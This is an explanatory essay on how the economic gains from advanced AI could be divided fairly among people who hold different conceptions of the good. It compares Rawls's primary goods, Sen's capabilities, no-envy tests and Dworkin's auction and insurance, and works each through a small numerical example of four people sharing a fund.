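# Distributing the gains from advanced AI among people with conflicting conceptions of the good

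## The question, and a four-person example

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with how a society should share benefits and burdens among its members. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the work people now do for pay, raises an old problem of that field in a new setting. Such systems could make a society much richer, but they could also weaken the link between work and income, so that a person's share would depend more on what they own and on what governments decide. The people sharing the gains disagree about what makes a life go well, so they also disagree about what a good share would be.

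Since the early 1970s, philosophers and economists have proposed tests of fair division that don't take sides in that disagreement. Under one of them, undominated diversity, a division fails if everyone would prefer one person's whole situation to another's. Those who devised the tests were mostly thinking of disability, talent and inherited wealth. Proposals to share AI's gains through dividends, public funds, free services or capital grants are much newer.

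### Where the surplus comes from, and who would get it

The surplus is the income and goods that advanced AI adds and that a society could distribute. It won't necessarily reach everyone. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI complements some workers and can replace others. As AI becomes more productive, wages rise for the first group and fall in absolute terms for the second. But total output grows, so a tax on the first group can fund a transfer that leaves both groups better off than before, at least if the tax doesn't make people work less. "Sharing the gains" could mean compensating the second group for its losses or keeping the ratio between the two groups' incomes steady. The tax rate needed for compensation eventually falls as AI improves, whereas keeping the ratio steady requires taxing a growing share of the first group's wages.

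That model includes only workers, but much of the worry about AI concerns the split between workers and owners. The labor share is the percentage of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits; the rest goes to capital, as profits, dividends, rents and interest. The labor share of American nonfarm business income was 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell to a record low of 52.8% the following quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

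AI is not to blame for most of this. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that the share fell below its postwar range of 60 to 65% early this century, well before the current systems existed, and Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, also places the low before the AI boom. Some economists doubt that the share fell at all. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, cited work suggesting that the decline disappears when the accounting rules are held constant over time. The case for expecting a larger capital share in future therefore rests mostly on theory.

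The theory turns on whether AI replaces human work or needs it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, offer a simple version. Human cognitive work (H) and AI both supply the instructions that run machines, and each earns roughly what it adds to output. Then, in their worked case,

$$\frac{\text{income from human cognitive work}}{\text{income from AI}} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{H}{AI}\right)^{\omega}$$

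where β is a fixed weight and ω reflects how easily one input can stand in for the other. AI grows faster than the human workforce, so H/AI shrinks towards zero. If ω is positive, AI can perform every essential task alone, and the ratio on the left shrinks as well. If ω is negative, people and AI need each other. Plentiful AI then becomes cheap while people stay scarce, and the ratio rises. In the first case, Growiec and colleagues argue, the scarce thing is eventually the hardware that AI runs on, and the owners of computers and robots collect a share of income that approaches 100%.

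*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) states the same threshold in terms of the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, which measures how strongly firms shift from one to the other when their relative price changes. More AI lowers the labor share if and only if this elasticity is above 1. Wages can rise even when the labor share falls. In the paper's numerical case, a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so the labor share drops by about 1%.

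In the past, accumulating capital pushed wages up, because hammers lose value when there are not enough hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch argues that this effect stops once robots can supply the hands.

Imas's main objection is that people may keep paying extra for human involvement, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person after software has done everything else. In one of his experiments, buyers valued an art print much more when a person had made it than when AI had. If machine-made goods become so abundant that people tire of them, spending could move to human services and keep the labor share up. Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely. He argues that people have kept inventing things to buy, whereas a Mongolian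 of the distant past might have predicted that rich descendants would run out of uses for horses and yogurt and spend everything on singers. As Imas stresses, nobody has the data on consumer demand that would settle this. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) also treats the decline of labor as likely but not certain.

A shift towards capital matters for fairness because people own such different amounts of it. Each person has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, but can accumulate or inherit any amount of capital. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reports that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%. Houses make up about half the wealth of poorer Americans, and an ordinary house gains little value from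 automation. Company shares gain more, and their ownership is more unequal still. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell puts American incomes before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public stock above 0.9.

Wages have so far distributed much of society's income without anyone having to decide what each person should get. If they stop doing so, taxes and transfers will have to do more, and the present system is poorly suited to that because it relies on taxing labor. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* argues that keeping existing laws is also a choice of distribution and needs a defense like any other.

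### What the gains are for

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, and it shows in how they rank the situations they could be in. One person may think a good life centers on raising children at home, another on prayer, and a third on building a business. A conception of the good is different from a view about justice, since people who want the same kind of life may disagree about who should pay for it, and people who want very different lives may agree about taxes.

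Some of this disagreement probably underlies the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee and 47.9% a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test and no work requirement. Economists preferred the basic income, with 37.4% supporting it and 13.7% supporting the job guarantee. These preferences may not reflect values, since a person can favor guaranteed jobs simply because they expect a job to pay better than a transfer. But values do affect how people would judge a policy's results. The economists expected a basic income to reduce the share of adults in the labor force by about 2 percentage points. Someone who sees paid work as a burden would count that as part of the gain, while someone who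 finds meaning or standing in work would count it as a loss.

The obvious way to stay out of such quarrels is to give everyone the same amount of cash. This is better than giving everyone the same goods, because people can choose for themselves. If each person received four oranges and six apples, those who prefer apples would trade with those who prefer oranges and both would end up happier, so identical bundles leave almost everybody worse off than they could be. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls money an imperfect index of the value even of material goods, and comparing things like opportunities requires other measures as well.

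Cash helps most with things that are for sale. A payment does more for a person who wants to travel than for one who wants a job that other people need done, or a village where the neighbors have time for each other. Prices matter too. Trammell imagines the very rich in an automated world bidding up the most beautiful beaches but taking no interest in ordinary houses near Kansas City. Equal payments would then do much more for someone content to live near Kansas City than for someone whose idea of a good life requires living by one of those beaches.

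People also have different endowments before any payment arrives. A person's endowment consists of external means, such as money and services, and internal traits, such as health and talents. Equal cash equalizes one part of it. The seriousness of the remaining differences depends on the life a person wants to lead, since a weak back ruins a farmer's plans but may hardly affect a novelist's.

A defender of equal cash can answer that it is neutral in another sense, because no official has to judge anyone's plans. That is a real advantage, but a procedure that ignores conceptions of the good can still produce results that favor some of them over others. The dispute is about whether a fair division needs neutrality in its procedure or in its results.

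### "No verdict" is different from "equal"

People's actual rankings will often disagree, so a test that relies on them may be unable to rank two situations. A partial ordering is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. It starts from the relation "at least as good as", which has to be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Two situations are equal if each is at least as good as the other, and unranked if neither is. A complete ordering has no unranked pairs.

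A painter wants free time and a welder wants a job. Each is offered a choice between a guaranteed job that pays 8,000 a year and a yearly payment of 10,000 without a job. The painter would choose any payment above 6,000, while the welder would give up the job only for more than 12,000. The painter therefore prefers the payment and the welder prefers the job. If one offer ranks above another only when both people prefer it, neither of these offers ranks above the other.

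If the payment rises to 10,100, both people prefer it to the original 10,000, so it ranks above the original. But the welder still prefers the job, and the higher payment and the job remain unranked. This means the original payment and the job were not equally good. If they had been, the higher payment, being better than the original, would by transitivity also be better than the job. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

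With a large enough improvement, one option does rank above the other. Above 12,000 both people choose the payment, and below 6,000 both choose the job. Between those amounts the options are unranked, and this range is as wide as the disagreement between the two people. A government that treated unranked options as equally good would conclude that an extra 100 makes the cash better, and the welder could rightly complain.

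### Four people and a fund of 20

We can compare the tests on one small example. A society has a fund of 20 units of money to divide among four people, Ada, Bela, Cai and Dora. They also differ in a trait that nobody can transfer, such as health. Ada and Bela have level 1, and Cai and Dora have level 3.

The four also differ in how much the trait matters to them. Each ranks situations by the sum

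money + trait × weight,

where the weight is 1 for Ada and Cai and 3 for Bela and Dora. The weight works as a rate of exchange. Ada would give up at most 1 unit of money for one more level of the trait, while Bela would give up as many as 3. So Bela has little of something that matters a great deal to Bela, and Cai has plenty of something to which Cai gives a low weight.

Each person's sums rank situations for that person. They do not measure happiness and cannot be used to compare welfare between people. If Bela's sum for a situation is 14 and Ada's is 8, it does not follow that Bela would be better off in it than Ada. Doubling all of Bela's sums would not change Bela's ranking.

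Suppose the society divides the fund equally, 5 units each. Ada's situation is then 5 units of money with trait level 1, and Cai's is 5 units with trait level 3. Each of the four can judge both situations by their own weight:

| Who judges | Weight | Ada's situation | Cai's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 |
| Bela | 3 | 5 + 1 × 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 |
| Cai | 1 | 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 |
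| Dora | 3 | 5 + 1 × 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 |

The number for Cai's situation is higher in every row, so all four people prefer it to Ada's, including Ada and Cai, who give the trait the lower weight. The four disagree only about the size of the gap, which Ada and Cai would value at 2 units of money and Bela and Dora at 6.

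## One list of goods for everyone: Rawls and Sen, from 1971

In the four-person example, everyone preferred Cai's situation to Ada's, although the two had the same amount of money. Whether Ada has a complaint depends on what counts as part of a share. The American philosopher John Rawls gave an influential answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He proposed measuring each person's share by the goods they have that help with almost any plan of life, and letting people choose their own plans.

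### Primary goods and the difference principle

Rawls called these primary goods and described them as things every rational person wants, whatever else they want. His essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) lists five kinds: basic liberties such as freedom of thought; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that come with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that people normally need to have a sense of their own worth.

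People with opposed ideals can agree to count these things. Someone who lives for prayer and someone who wants to build a business both need freedom of thought and can use an income. Anyone can also check, at least roughly, what a person earns or whether the law protects their religion. Rawls thought citizens would never reach practical agreement on how to compare the success of two lives, let alone their worth.

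The list is less neutral than it looks, though. The philosopher Allan Gibbard taught in a high school in Ghana for two years before he studied under Rawls. In an interview, Adler and Weymark's *Allan Gibbard* (2021), he recalls that his academic family prized a free and enquiring mind, while the people he met in Ghana seemed to stress good behavior and obedience in raising children. He wrote a paper for Rawls arguing that many people lack the goals Rawls attributes to the parties in his thought experiment, who choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it.

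In 1971 Rawls left it unclear whether the list rested on general facts about what people want. In the 1982 essay he derived it from an ideal of the citizen as someone who can act on a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He wrote that a survey of people's actual aims might find few in common. Deriving the list from an ideal makes it harder to refute with observations from Ghana. But people who see no value in revising their way of life must then accept a measure that Rawls built partly around the ability to do so.

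Rawls's principles of justice regulate how a society distributes the goods. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects of success. Inequalities in the remaining goods are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a rule Rawls called the difference principle. Suppose one set of laws would give the poorest group an income of 10 and everyone else 12, while another would give the poorest 15 and everyone else 40. If both sets secure the liberties and opportunities, the difference principle favors the second.

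The least advantaged are a group, not the single worst-off person. *Who are the least advantaged?* explains that the principle allows some trade-off between gains and losses within that group but gives the group absolute priority over everyone better off. Rawls conceded that defining the group was a serious difficulty.

Because the principle compares goods and not satisfaction, nobody can claim more by being hard to please. Rawls imagines one person who is happy with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equal incomes leave the second person less satisfied, but Rawls denies that this is unfair. He argues that people have some part in forming their tastes, and that those who fitted their tastes to their means shouldn't have to pay for those who didn't. In his view, society is responsible for providing fair shares, within which individuals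 must then plan their lives.

This argument works only as far as people can change what they want, as Rawls acknowledged. Vallentyne (2003), in *Distribution of What?*, raises the case of someone born with a need that is hard to change, such as needing expensive medication to be happy. Many would think it unjust to give this person no more resources than someone without the need. Lifelong religious commitments are also an awkward case, because believers often don't regard them as tastes they could replace with cheaper ones.

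### The indexing problem

Incomes are easy to compare, but once there are several goods, we have to decide how much of one makes up for less of another. In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, Wolff (2013) says that one arrangement is better than another if it offers at least as much of every primary good and more of at least one. But one arrangement may offer more opportunity and less wealth, or a higher income and less power. Comparing the two then requires an index, a formula that turns a bundle of goods into one number. Wolff complains that Rawls saw the problem but did not deal with it properly, telling us instead to rely on intuition.

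For example, suppose the poorest group in a society could have either an income of 20 and 2 units of power over how their workplace is run, or an income of 16 and 4 units of power. If a unit of power is worth *w* units of income, the first bundle is worth 20 + 2*w* and the second 16 + 4*w*, so the second is better whenever *w* is above 2. A worker who wants a say in how the workplace is run might put *w* at 3, and one who works only to pay for evenings at home might put it at 1. Using the difference principle to choose between the two arrangements requires a value for *w*, and the workers disagree about that value because they have different conceptions of the good.

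Rawls's order of priority removes part of the problem. Since no amount of money can make up for a lost liberty, the formula leaves out basic liberties, along with fair equality of opportunity. It still has to cover income and wealth, the powers of office, and the social bases of self-respect. In the 1982 essay Rawls mostly avoided weighing these against each other by using what he called the simplest form of the difference principle, which considers only income and wealth. He admitted that this would probably not settle the choice between a democracy with private property and democratic socialism, because he assumed that choice would depend on all three kinds of goods. He also suggested that a society could agree on the formula's general form at the start and have legislators fill in the weights later, as it learned more about its circumstances. But those legislators would have their own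 conceptions of the good.

Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, proposed doing without an index. He argued that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing one, and restated the difference principle using a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. This approach doesn't assume that *w* has a correct value. But there may then be no single worst-off group for the principle to favor, since one group may have the least money and another the least power.

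Gibbard also found that his version conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which an arrangement is better if everyone prefers it. In *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, Kaplow (2007) finds a similar conflict for standards based on several kinds of means generally. Rawls did not consider the conflict serious, because the Pareto principle had only a subordinate role in his theory.

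In a 2015 interview with Adler and Weymark, Gibbard still found it appealing to make society responsible for primary goods and individuals responsible for what they do with them. But he thought the theory is indefinite until someone explains how to index the goods. When Weymark suggested that nobody had dealt with the problem satisfactorily, Gibbard replied that he wasn't sure.

### From goods to capabilities

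The economist Amartya Sen argued that even a perfect index of primary goods would measure the wrong thing. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism about goods. He argued that goods matter for what they do for people, which varies with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size, since larger people need more food and clothing. People differ too much for equal goods to be a fair guide to equal advantage.

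The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* illustrates the objection with two people who have equal money. One is blind and has no arms or legs, and must spend the money on equipment and help. The other has good eyesight and full use of her limbs, so she can spend far more of hers on what she likes.

Sen tested several rules on the case of a person with a disability. Utilitarianism, which maximizes total satisfaction, could give this person less than others if the disability reduced the satisfaction they got from each extra unit of income. A rule that equalized satisfaction would give the person more, but not if a cheerful temperament or religious faith made them as content as everyone else. The difference principle would give neither more nor less on account of the disability. Sen argued that if we still think the cheerful person has a claim to help, the claim must be based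 on what the person is able to do.

Sen used the term "basic capabilities" for abilities such as moving about, getting enough nourishment, having clothing and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. In the vocabulary that grew out of this proposal, a functioning is something a person does or is, and a capability is a real freedom to achieve functionings. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who has no food, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

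Rawls had set disability aside. He wrote in Sen and Williams that the first problem of justice concerns people whose capacities fall within a normal range, and that a solution for them might later be extended to harder cases. He accepted that Sen's capabilities might be needed alongside primary goods to deal with special medical needs. This answers only part of Sen's objection, which also concerned ordinary differences within the normal range.

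In the four-person example, Rawls's and Sen's measures can differ because of the trait. Health is not one of Rawls's five social goods, so on his measure the four people have equal shares once each has 5 units of money. On Sen's measure, Ada and Bela are at a disadvantage if a low level of the trait limits what they can do.

Capabilities don't remove the disagreement about the good. Vallentyne asks whether the capability to see well matters more than the capability to move about easily. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers such questions by appealing to basic facts of human nature, while Elizabeth Anderson counts the capabilities that people need to function as free and equal citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics object to any public standard that relies on a theory of human flourishing, because citizens of a free society will hold opposed theories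 of it. Sen himself called the weighing of capabilities a serious problem, comparable in many ways to the one Rawls faced.

### How much can every weighting agree on?

Sen responded by claiming less. He proposed what became known as the intersection approach, which ranks one bundle above another only if it is better under every admissible weighting.

Suppose four people think that a unit of mobility is worth, respectively, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of sight. All of them would give up 0.1 units of sight for a unit of mobility, and none would give up 0.6. If the loss is 0.3, the first two would accept it and the other two would refuse, so the approach does not rank the two situations. In a later paper, *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen treats such gaps as an essential part of rational reflection and holds that theories of justice should make room for them.

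The result depends on which weightings are admissible. The most cautious choice is to admit every weighting that gives each good positive weight. The approach then reduces to goods dominance: one bundle ranks above another only if it has at least as much of every listed good and more of at least one. If a bundle has less of even one good, some weighting will make that good important enough to reverse the ranking.

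Agreement of this kind becomes rare as the list of goods grows. Take two bundles and suppose that, for each of *k* goods, a separate toss of a fair coin decides which bundle has more. The first bundle has more of everything with probability (1/2)^*k*, and so does the second. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k+\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k=2^{1-k}$$

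This is 1/2 for two goods, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

Real holdings are correlated, because people with high incomes also tend to have better health and more say at work. Dominance is therefore more common than the coin tosses suggest. If holdings follow a joint normal distribution, for example, and the correlation between any two goods is 0.5, the probability of dominance is 2/(*k* + 1):

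| Goods on the list | Independent holdings | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2/11 |

Even with this much correlation, goods dominance leaves more than four-fifths of pairs unranked when there are ten goods.

Compensation makes the gaps larger because it gives more of one good to people who have less of another. When the four people have 5 units of money each, Cai's situation dominates Ada's, because Cai has the same money and more of the trait. Suppose society then takes 0.1 units of money from each of Cai and Dora and gives 0.1 to each of Ada and Bela. Ada now has 5.1 units of money and trait level 1, while Cai has 4.9 units and trait level 3. Ada has more money and Cai has more of the trait, so neither situation dominates the other.

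But all four people still prefer Cai's situation to Ada's after this tiny transfer. With a weight of 1 on the trait, Ada's situation scores 6.1 and Cai's scores 7.9. With a weight of 3, the scores are 8.1 and 13.9. Only someone who gave the trait a weight below 0.1 would prefer Ada's situation, and nobody in this society gives it so little weight.

Admitting only weights between 1 and 3 would restore the verdict, but someone would have to justify that range. In 1979 Sen expected people's preferences to be uniform enough to rank some bundles of capabilities, and expected that a society's established conventions about what is important would have to rank the rest. But a convention can differ from what some members of the society want, and a minority may reject it altogether. Goods dominance avoids relying on conventions by counting only what all possible weightings agree on, so it ignores the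 conceptions of the good that Ada, Bela, Cai and Dora actually hold.

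## Equal bidding power and insurance: Dworkin, 1981

By the time Sen wrote, economists already had a test that does depend on what people want from life. A division meets the no-envy test when nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits the test to Duncan Foley, who proposed it in 1967. Serge-Christophe Kolm and Hal Varian developed it in the early 1970s.

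In the technical sense used here, a person envies a neighbor if they would prefer to trade places, whether or not they resent the neighbor's success. Each person compares situations only by their own ranking, so nobody has to decide whether one person is happier than another.

If everyone prefers more goods to fewer, no bundle in an envy-free division dominates another, because the person with the smaller bundle would prefer the larger one. The no-envy test also rules out many divisions that goods dominance allows.

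Giving everyone identical bundles always passes the envy test, but it can be wasteful, as with the oranges and apples. Economists therefore looked for divisions that are also efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Under standard assumptions, a market in which everyone starts with the same income meets both conditions. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each person could have bought anyone else's bundle and chose not to.

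### The auction

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of justice on equal bidding power in 1981. He imagined castaways on a desert island who must divide everything on it. Each receives the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer offers the island's resources in lots, which anyone may ask to have split, and adjusts the prices until every lot sells. Anyone can then ask to rerun the process, and the auction ends only when nobody wants to. People bid according to the lives they hope to lead, so their conceptions of the good help set the prices.

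Suppose Eli and Fay must divide 12 units of computing time and 12 units of farmland. Eli values a unit of computing twice as much as a unit of land, and Fay does the reverse. If they split everything evenly, each gets 6 units of computing and 6 of land, and values that share at 2 × 6 + 6 = 18.

Eli and Fay now each get 12 tokens. If the auctioneer tries a price of 1.2 for computing and 0.8 for land, Eli wants 10 units of computing and Fay wants 15 units of land. Some computing is left over and there isn't enough land, so the prices have to change. At a price of 1 for both, Eli buys all the computing and Fay buys all the land. Each values their own bundle at 24 and the other's at 12.

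No-envy and efficiency would not be enough without the tokens. Suppose Fay gets all the land and 3 units of computing, and Eli gets the other 9 units of computing. Eli values both bundles at 18, and Fay values Fay's bundle at 27 and Eli's at 9, so neither envies the other. The division is also efficient, because no trade could help both of them, yet Fay gets all the gains over the even split. Equal tokens rule this division out, because Fay would buy both goods only if land cost twice as much as computing, and at those prices Fay's bundle costs three times as much as Eli's.

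Dworkin had a similar reason for wanting an auction. Williams and Otsuka explain in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* that many divisions can be free of envy, and that it would be unfair for an official to pick one arbitrarily. For example, if the official converted everything into goods that one castaway dislikes and gave everyone identical bundles, there would be no envy, but that castaway could still complain. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) describes Dworkin's defense of markets on grounds of equality as surprising, since people usually regard markets as a source of inequality.

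### Expensive tastes

In the auction, the cost of a way of life depends on what other people want. Suppose Fay comes to share Eli's taste for computing. Computing now costs twice as much as land, and the best bundle either can afford is worth 18 to them. Eli's best bundle was worth 24 before, and only Fay's tastes have changed.

Dworkin did not think this gave Eli a claim to extra tokens. He treated the mix of tastes in a society as one of the facts that determine an equal share, like the amount of land on the island. If Eli received more tokens, Fay would get less because Eli wanted something that others wanted too.

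This is also why he rejected equality of welfare, under which people with costly ambitions would get more. Roemer and Trannoy explain in *Equality of Opportunity* (2013) that Dworkin's test is whether people identify with their tastes. Someone who is glad to love rare wine has no claim to extra money, but someone with an unwanted addiction may have one, because the craving is more like a handicap.

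Rawls had argued that people have some part in forming their tastes. That argument is hard to apply to a believer raised in a demanding faith, who may never have chosen it. Dworkin holds believers responsible for their faith even if they didn't choose it, because they stand by it and wouldn't want to be rid of it. The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen thought this held people responsible for too much. In their view, people should bear the consequences of their genuine choices, but upbringing and circumstances can shape ambitions they didn't choose (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006, *Compensation and Responsibility*).

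### Why traits break the auction

Eli and Fay could swap computing for land, but nobody can sell good eyesight. In the four-person example, every division of the fund of 20 leaves someone envious.

Ada and Bela both have trait level 1, so they must receive the same amount of money, or the one with less would envy the other. The same goes for Cai and Dora, who both have level 3. The only choice left is the money gap *g*, which is how much more Ada and Bela each get than Cai and Dora.

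Ada and Cai each value the two extra trait levels at 2 units of money. Ada envies Cai if *g* is less than 2, and Cai envies Ada if *g* is more than 2, so this pair needs a gap of exactly 2 to avoid envy. Bela and Dora each value the two levels at 6 units, so they need a gap of exactly 6.

| Gap | Money for Ada and Bela, each | Money for Cai and Dora, each | Who envies someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Ada, Bela |
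| 2 | 6 | 4 | Bela |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | Bela, Cai |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | Cai |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | Cai, Dora |

A bigger fund would not help, because the conflict is about the gap and not the total.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet trace conflicts like this to two principles that each seem reasonable. The first is that people who differ only in a trait that calls for compensation should end up in situations they regard as equally good. The second is that people with the same trait should get the same amount of money, whatever they want from life. The first principle requires a gap of 2 for one pair and 6 for the other, while the second requires the same gap for both. No-envy implies both principles, so no distribution can satisfy it here.

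Economists had already run into this problem with skills. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people differ in how much they can produce, there may be no division that is both efficient and free of envy. Suppose one person can produce 10 units of goods in a day and would give up a day's leisure for 6 units or more. Another can produce only 2 units in a day and would want at least 4 for giving up the leisure. The efficient arrangement is for the first to work and the second to rest. The worker then envies the one who is resting unless the worker gets at least 6 units more. But the one who is resting envies the worker if the difference is above 4. (There are other efficient arrangements, but in all of them the second person works for nothing, and so envies the first.)

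The trouble arises because an hour of a skilled person's time is valuable both to others as work and to that person as leisure. In *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, Kranich (2017) proves that efficient, envy-free divisions exist under standard assumptions if people can use their resources only for production. That condition fits a data center better than it fits a person's time. If machines eventually did all the work, differences in skill would matter less for this problem, but differences in health would remain.

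### Insurance behind a veil

One possible repair is to auction people's talents along with the land. Arneson (1989) describes a version in which everyone starts adult life with an equal, tradable share in everybody's talents, which amounts to owning blocks of other people's time. Dworkin rejected this because he thought it would enslave the talented, who would then envy people with no talents worth buying. A gifted surgeon who wanted to write poetry would have to outbid everyone who needed an operation, and might have to spend most days in surgery to pay for a few free hours. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes both the slavery and the envy claims, and argues that dropping the talent auction leaves an inequality that egalitarians can't justify.

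Dworkin's own solution was insurance. He distinguished option luck, the outcome of deliberate gambles, from brute luck, such as being born blind. A farmer who plants a risky crop and loses it has no claim on a neighbor who planted a safe one. A fair chance to insure against brute luck turns it into option luck. Nobody can insure against a disability they already have, so Dworkin proposed working out what insurance people would have bought if they had equal means and knew how common each misfortune was, but not whether it would happen to them. The government would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits as transfers.

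For example, suppose that Ada, Bela, Cai and Dora each have 5 units of money and know their own weight but not their trait level, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. They dislike risk, so they would rather have a middling sum for certain than an even chance of a high or a low one. At a fair price, each can agree to give up 1 unit if their level turns out to be 3 in exchange for 1 extra unit if it turns out to be 1.

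Ada and Cai would each insure for 1 unit. Each would then have 6 units of money at level 1 and 4 at level 3, for a sum of 7 either way. Bela and Dora would each insure for 3 units. Each would then have 8 at level 1 and 2 at level 3, for a sum of 11 either way. Given their actual levels, Ada gets 6, Bela 8, Cai 4 and Dora 2. These amounts total 20, so the fund can cover them.

Ada still envies Bela, who has the same trait and more money, and Dora envies Cai for the same reason. Dworkin would answer that Ada could have bought Bela's policy but didn't want it, because it would have left Ada with only 2 units of money at level 3. Nobody envied anyone else's prospects when they chose their policies.

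A real government couldn't find out what each person would have bought, so Dworkin suggested using the average level of cover, or the most common one. The average here is 2 units, so Ada and Bela would get 7 each, and Cai and Dora would get 3 each. This is the gap of 4 in the table, where Bela envies Cai and Dora, and Cai envies Ada and Bela.

Dworkin applied the same method to low earnings. According to First Things' *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of his 2000 book, most people would insure only for an income high enough for a decent standard of living. The average level of cover would then set the income that a just society guarantees. Dworkin never gave a figure, but he was sure it was well above what American welfare programs provided. He also recognized that the scheme depends on people not knowing what they will earn. If they knew, low earners would buy a lot of cover, high earners would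 buy hardly any, and the premiums would not pay for the benefits.

### Is it enough to have had a fair chance to insure?

Many people would choose not to insure fully against blindness, because the premiums would be ruinous and even a huge payment might not make up for the loss of sight. Those who became blind would then still envy those who did not. Pomona College concludes that insurance may be the best anyone can do for people with handicaps, but that it does not meet the envy test.

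The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks Dworkin should be troubled by this. Otsuka argues that equality of resources requires eliminating any envy that remains after bad luck strikes, unless the victims turned down affordable insurance that would have fully compensated them. Where no such insurance exists, he accepts that equality would require enormous transfers and could leave everyone miserable. He sees this as a reason to give equality less than absolute weight, which Dworkin was unwilling to do.

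Dworkin replied that equality requires people to be "equally situated with respect to risk", not equally well off once the outcomes are known. Full compensation is also a kind of insurance policy, with very high benefits and premiums, that everyone would be forced to buy. Williams defends Dworkin by returning to the auction, where selling land only in stadium-sized plots would be unfair to people who want a tennis court. He argues that it is similarly unfair to impose full cover on people who would rather run some risk and keep more money for other things.

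Otsuka describes a case where everybody runs the same risk of a horrible mental illness, and the only insurance is expensive and pays for a treatment that barely works. Then someone discovers a cheap cure. Otsuka thinks this plainly brings society closer to equality, even though people had an equal chance to insure all along. Dworkin disagreed, saying that the cure preserved equality but didn't improve it. Williams makes this less puzzling by separating two kinds of judgment. We can say that the world is fairer with the cure and still hold that a society that couldn't have treated the illness wasn't acting unjustly. This makes Dworkin's position consistent, but his theory then covers less of what people mean when they call a situation unfair.

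### When insurance helps the better off

The economist John Roemer found that insurance can also move money in the wrong direction. Roemer and Trannoy describe two people, Andrea and Bob. Bob has a handicap and gets half as much welfare as Andrea from any amount of wealth. Behind the veil, each could turn out to be either person, and both dislike risk.

Suppose there are 12 units of wealth to divide, and people behind the veil value each outcome by the square root of the welfare it brings. They would then choose Andrea's wealth *a* and Bob's wealth *b* to maximize

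$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{b/2}\qquad\text{with } a+b=12.$$

The solution is *a* = 8 and *b* = 4, so Bob, who has the handicap, also gets half as much money as Andrea. Someone who might become either of them would choose this split because money does more good for Andrea. Equal welfare would require the opposite split, with 4 for Andrea and 8 for Bob.

This didn't happen in the four-person example because a unit of money added the same amount to a person's sum at either trait level, whereas Bob's handicap makes money less useful to him. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks insurance works well against fire and theft, which only reduce what people own, but that we shouldn't rely on it for accidents that harm people directly. The victims may have less use for money afterward, and if so, a market will send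 the money to others.

In *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004) show that the problem goes beyond this case. In their formal model, Dworkin's veil often favors the better off. They conclude that impartiality is not enough for justice and propose adding a principle of solidarity.

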